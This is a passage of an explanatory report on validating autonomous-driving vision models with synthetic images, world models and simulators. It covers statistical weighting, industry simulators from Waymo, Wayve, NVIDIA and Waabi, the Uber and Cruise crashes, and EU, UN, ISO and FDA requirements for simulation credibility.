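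Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, and a tester runs 500 tests in fog and 500 in clear weather. The model fails 50 times in fog and once in clear weather. Each failure in fog has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the one in clear weather has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is

(50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 ≈ 0.3%

The unweighted failure rate would be 5.1%. The weighted estimate depends heavily on chance, because the single failure in clear weather contributes about twice as much to it as all 50 failures in fog. With no failures in clear weather, the weighted estimate would be 0.1%, and with three it would be 0.7%.

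For a fixed number of tests, the estimate is most precise if the tester samples each situation s in proportion to p(s) · √f(s), where p(s) is the probability of the situation in real use and f(s) is the probability that the system fails in it. The tester doesn't know f(s) in advance. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes adaptive methods, which use the results so far to decide what to test next. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines importance sampling with control variates to reduce the variance further.

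All these methods need p(s). If fog actually made up 2% of driving, the estimate above would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. Badithela and colleagues warn that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, which can bias the result. For edited images, a tester might get the frequency of fog from weather records or driving logs, but nobody knows the probability of a particular foggy image. The tester also has to know q(s), and a search that keeps only the hardest images does not provide it. The weighting also doesn't correct for differences between synthetic and real fog, so the tester would still need real pairs.

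### Finding a failure, ranking models, estimating a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. Finding a failure requires less, because the tester doesn't need a random sample or data on how often each case occurs. One edited image with a correct label can suggest a failure, and a few real photographs can confirm it.

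A small, planned set of images can also help identify the cause of a failure. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) varies several features of a scene at once, using statistical designs from industrial experiments. Seven features with two values each make 128 combinations, but the smallest such design needs only eight. The analysis estimates how much each feature affects the model's error, but a design this small cannot separate the effect of one feature from the joint effect of two others.

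Ranking models does not require the synthetic scores to equal the real ones, but the gap has to be similar for each model. If model A's score shifts by a and model B's by b when the tester switches to synthetic images, then

synthetic lead of A = real lead of A + (a − b)

Synthetic images rank two models in the same order as real images if the gap between the models' real failure rates is larger than the difference in how much synthetic testing shifts each rate. Several medical and driving studies found that synthetic and real rankings agreed well, but mostly among models whose results differed widely.

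Zhi and colleagues used the same kind of test in two comparisons, and it succeeded in only one. They first compared four models on 76 real drone images of road debris and 200 edited ones, using an F1 score, which penalises both missed debris and false alarms. All four models scored between 0.076 and 0.205 lower on the edited images, but their order stayed the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash led by 0.20 on the real images, more than the difference between any two models' drops. The other three were within 0.075 of one another, and the data could not establish their order.

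In the second comparison, Faster R-CNN came first of four detectors on real images and last on synthetic ones, and three of the six pairs of detectors changed order. Faster R-CNN had led RF-DETR by only 1.3 points on the real images. Its score rose by 5.9 points on the synthetic images, while RF-DETR's rose by 20.0. The two sets showed different kinds of scene, so the reversal may have come from the choice of scenes rather than how the images were made, but it would mislead a buyer either way.

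An overall ranking of models may also depend on how often the car will encounter each condition, for example if one model is better in fog and another at night.

Estimating a real failure rate requires every term in the risk sum, including a limit on unlisted situations. For fallen trees, the tester would multiply the corrected failure rate of 17% by the frequency of fallen trees. The standard error of the 17% is roughly 15% of its value. If the driving logs contain only three fallen trees, the standard error of their frequency is about 58% of its value, and the standard error of the product is about 60% of its value. Perfect synthetic images would reduce this only to 58%, so searching more driving logs would help more.

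## Synthetic tests in industry and regulation

Driving companies have the recorded journeys needed to compare synthetic tests with real ones, but they publish few such comparisons. Several now create test scenes with world models, which generate what a moving car's sensors would record. Regulators accept simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer shows that its simulator is accurate enough for the purpose.

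### World models at Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. According to Waymo (2026), it generates both camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can use text prompts to make changes such as adding snow or turning day to night, and they can rearrange the road layout and traffic. They can also change what the car did in a recorded drive. For example, if the car gave way to another vehicle, they can have it drive on and see whether that would have been safe.

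The model can also invent whole scenes, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. Waymo argues that Genie 3 can depict things Waymo's cars have never encountered because it was trained on a huge variety of video. But Waymo had to train the model separately to turn video into lidar data, so the lidar data for an elephant is an extrapolation from other objects, and Waymo may have no real scan to check it against. Waymo's cars also carry radar, which the company's announcement doesn't list among the model's outputs. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

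*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from the British company Wayve that generates views from several cameras at once and produces both common and rare scenes from structured descriptions. Its successor, GAIA-3, can also create what-if versions of dangerous situations and show the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle. Wayve reports that simulated tests closely mirror real driving results and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before (James, 2025, *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). The article gives no data for either claim, and the second could mean that the rejection rate fell from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate world models for safety testing.

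NVIDIA has published more detail about OmniDreams, its model that generates camera images and can turn a recorded daytime scene into a night or snow scene. To test whether vehicles and lanes appear where the simulator put them, NVIDIA ran a vehicle detector and a lane detector on generated versions of 1,000 clips held out of training. The final version of the model scored 0.400 out of 1 for vehicles and 0.828 for lanes. The company's summary compares only three versions of the generator and omits the detectors' scores on the real clips, so a reader can't tell how many of the errors come from the generator and how many from the detectors.

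NVIDIA also checked whether OmniDreams ranks driving models correctly. It ran four models through 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings, and the ranking was the same in both. This was a fairly easy test, because three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras, and most people would have guessed their order.

The comparison also involved no new real drives. NVIDIA considers NuRec a strong substitute for the real recording as long as the car stays near the recorded route, which is reasonable. But the main attraction of OmniDreams is that it can follow a car far from that route, where NuRec is too unreliable to serve as a check.

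### Driving the same situation twice

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has compared simulated drives with real ones. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same software there and measures how far apart the two paths are:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun, Waabi's founder, prefers this to comparing totals, such as the number of hard brakes. Totals can match even when the causes differ. For example, a truck might brake in simulation because it falsely detects a pedestrian, and on the road because it mistakes a piece of tyre for an obstacle.

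Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. If the remaining 0.3% is an error relative to how far the truck has driven, a truck that travels at 100 kilometres an hour for 20 seconds covers 556 metres and has an error of about 1.7 metres. An error of that size may be harmless along the lane, but a sideways error would put part of the truck in the next lane.

An average can also hide a bad failure. If 99 drives score 99.9% and one scores 80%, the average is still 99.7%. The five examples in Urtasun's article are ordinary manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and letting other vehicles merge, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. They support using the simulator for ordinary motorway driving. Urtasun calls the overall result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator replicates real driving, which is too strong a claim without the number of paired drives, the spread of their scores or any results for rare hazards.

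Recorded drives rebuilt in simulation can also supply matching real and synthetic images, like those Cheng and colleagues compared. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 168 recorded clips inside a detailed 3D model of two Korean districts, then used a diffusion model to make the rendered scenes look photographic. They trained detectors on the resulting images, and one reached 93% of the accuracy it achieved with real images from the same districts.

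### Testing a vision model and testing a car

Most of the studies in earlier sections gave a model a picture and checked its answer. The companies mostly run closed-loop simulations, in which the model's actions move the car and change what it sees next, as in the repainted simulator of Baresi and colleagues. These simulations also have to reproduce the brakes, tyres, software delays and other drivers' reactions accurately.

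Suppose a driving model recognises a fallen tree 40 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the brakes respond after half a second. On a dry road, the car might slow by 7 metres per second every second and stop after about 21 metres. On snow, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, it would need about 55 metres and would hit the tree. The model would still pass a recognition test on an edited snowy photograph, because the test doesn't measure whether the car can stop in time.

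A closed-loop simulation can also miss a crash if its physics don't match its images. In NVIDIA's system, OmniDreams generates the images and a separate program tracks the car's motion. Requesting snow changes only the images, so the tester must also make the simulated road slippery.

### Two crashes and what the record can show

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate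 safety procedures as a contributing factor.

The finding about the design suggests that Uber either had not simulated such a crossing or had not acted on the result. Uber could also have simulated one and missed the problem. Some simulators skip the vision model and give the planning software a list of correctly labelled objects. In such a test, the software would have received the correct label for the pedestrian throughout.

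After the crash, Uber ran newer software on the recorded sensor data and told investigators that the car would have started braking about four seconds before the impact. So simulation could reproduce the situation once people knew about it, but that doesn't show that anyone would have thought to test it beforehand.

The second crash, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, was more unusual. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

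In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below one per 100 million miles, and road testing could not have covered that distance before the launch.

An edited photograph could not have exposed the fault either, because the fault depended on how the car interpreted a collision and what it did next. A closed-loop simulation might have exposed it if the simulation had included a person trapped under the car. A US recall notice has to describe the defect and the remedy, but not the tests that missed the defect, so the filing can't be used to determine whether Cruise had simulated this case. Investigators of future crashes would need a dated record of each company's simulated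 scenarios and results to answer that question.

### Safety standards for cars that have not broken down

Both cars failed without any part breaking. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards. They come from what the standard calls functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system's specification or performance isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a camera model that works as designed but doesn't recognise fallen trees has a functional insufficiency, and a fallen tree is the triggering condition that exposes it.

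The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazards, look for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Edited images are well suited to testing known triggering conditions and can reveal new ones, but they can't show how many remain undiscovered. Developers may use simulation for this work, but they have to justify its validity.

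ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach and the older standard for faults, ISO 26262, to AI components. It emphasizes data, including whether training and test data cover the conditions in which the system will operate. A developer who follows it would need to explain why edited images are suitable test data and what they leave out. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years, so its first review is due in late 2027.

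Neither document is law in itself, but regulators do refer to ISO 21448. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that UN vehicle rules require an "AI management system" aligned with that standard and others. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the proposal as a way to oversee data, development and validation without prescribing separate AI tests for each product.

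### What the EU requires of a simulator

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. One part deals with the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of programs that a manufacturer uses for simulated tests. It asks about five properties:

- what the toolchain can do, and the risks of relying on it
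- how accurately it reproduces real data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience its users need
- whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

The manufacturer has to document the models and their assumptions, check the software for errors and find out which inputs affect the results most. It then compares simulated results with physical tests and estimates the remaining uncertainty. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

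Margins are easy to apply to distances. If simulated gaps between vehicles can be wrong by half a metre, a simulated gap of 30 centimetres shouldn't count as a pass. The right margin is less clear when a vision model either recognises a fallen tree or doesn't. The tester could require recognition from further away, but that wouldn't help if the model recognises the synthetic tree but misses real ones at every distance. The regulation sets no universal pass mark for accuracy, and a lot therefore depends on which comparisons the manufacturer chooses and how closely the approval authority examines them.

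The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on virtual toolchains unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in preparation for lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. In one new test, the tester blocks the car's path with an object the size of the smallest person the car should detect, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once the tester removes the object. This is similar to adding an object to a photograph and then removing it, but with a real car and a real object. The test is practical to stage because the cars drive at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

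EU law also includes UN rules for systems that assist a human driver. These rules, published on EUR-Lex, have their own annex on virtual toolchains, so credibility requirements aren't limited to driverless cars.

### The new UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. It becomes law at the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of them object. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect through each country's own rules.

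According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing, and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the same duty for track and road tests, which can also be unrepresentative. GlobalAutoRegs also records an amendment proposed in June that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a world model, the documentation should include the conditions in which nobody has compared the model with real driving.

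Authorities can also run confirmatory tests to check a manufacturer's results. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, would specify that these tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. Simulations are easier to repeat, but if the simulator is wrong, repeating the simulation gives the same wrong answer. A track test of the same situation would be a better check.

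Many practical details are unsettled. A draft guidance document on simulation credibility adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and the working group was still discussing it in October. Participants in a May workshop on virtual testing for vehicle rules more generally still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, among other things (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026). The next phase of work on the automated driving rules will revisit credibility and testing. Japan has also asked whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from seeing to deciding, need their own requirements, since investigators may struggle to reproduce the systems' decisions.

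China has told the forum that it is writing more detailed national rules based on the technical regulation. The US has moved more slowly. Its road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited public comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on advanced testing methods, and will accept comments on the update until at least July 2027.

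### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in November 2023 on using computer models as evidence for medical devices. Developers first define the question the model will help answer. They then judge the risk of relying on the model by how much the decision depends on it rather than on other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the stronger the validation should be.

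By this reasoning, edited X-rays need little validation if a hospital uses them only to decide which real scans to collect, but far more if they replace a clinical test. However, the guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning models, such as a diffusion model that edits X-rays. Developers of these models could still apply its reasoning.

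FDA researchers have shown that physics-based synthetic images can work. In a 2018 study, they compared two types of breast imaging by simulating breast tissue and X-ray exposures for 2,986 imaginary patients, and reached the same conclusion as a trial with real patients. That study compared imaging machines, so it does not show that a learned generator can reveal how often a diagnostic model fails. The toolkit by Kahaki and colleagues at the FDA addresses part of that problem by checking synthetic images for impossible anatomy.

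### Can rare hazards be tested any other way?

Like Kalra and Paddock, Urtasun argues that serious crashes are too rare for road testing alone to establish safety. Urtasun also considers recreating dangerous situations for a test ethically problematic and often impossible. Wayve's chief scientist, Jamie Shotton, told Automotive World that GAIA-2 allows "infinitely more tests than we can do in the real world".

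Some also argue for using simulation in official approval. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) describes physical tests of driver assistance as accurate but slow, costly and hard to extend to many situations, and proposes moving towards fully virtual approval. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London of the simulation company rFpro argues that the UN rules have already made simulation compulsory. rFpro, Waabi and Wayve all depend on simulation, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

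Others doubt that the tools are ready. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. A specialist quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International warned that simulators already struggle to cover everything relevant to driver assistance, and that automated driving is several times more complex. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules as a beginning but not as definitive validation of the technology.

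Serious crashes are rare, which is a strong reason to use simulation but also leaves few real events to check the simulator against. The UN rules are therefore right to require track and road tests as well.

Testers can also stage some dangerous situations on a track, using dummies and soft obstacles instead of people and trees, which weakens the claim that these situations are too dangerous to test with real cars. They can't stage a tornado or every kind of fallen tree. But they could stage a few dozen hazards both on a track and in the simulator, run the same software in each, and publish every pair of results, including those in which only the real car failed.
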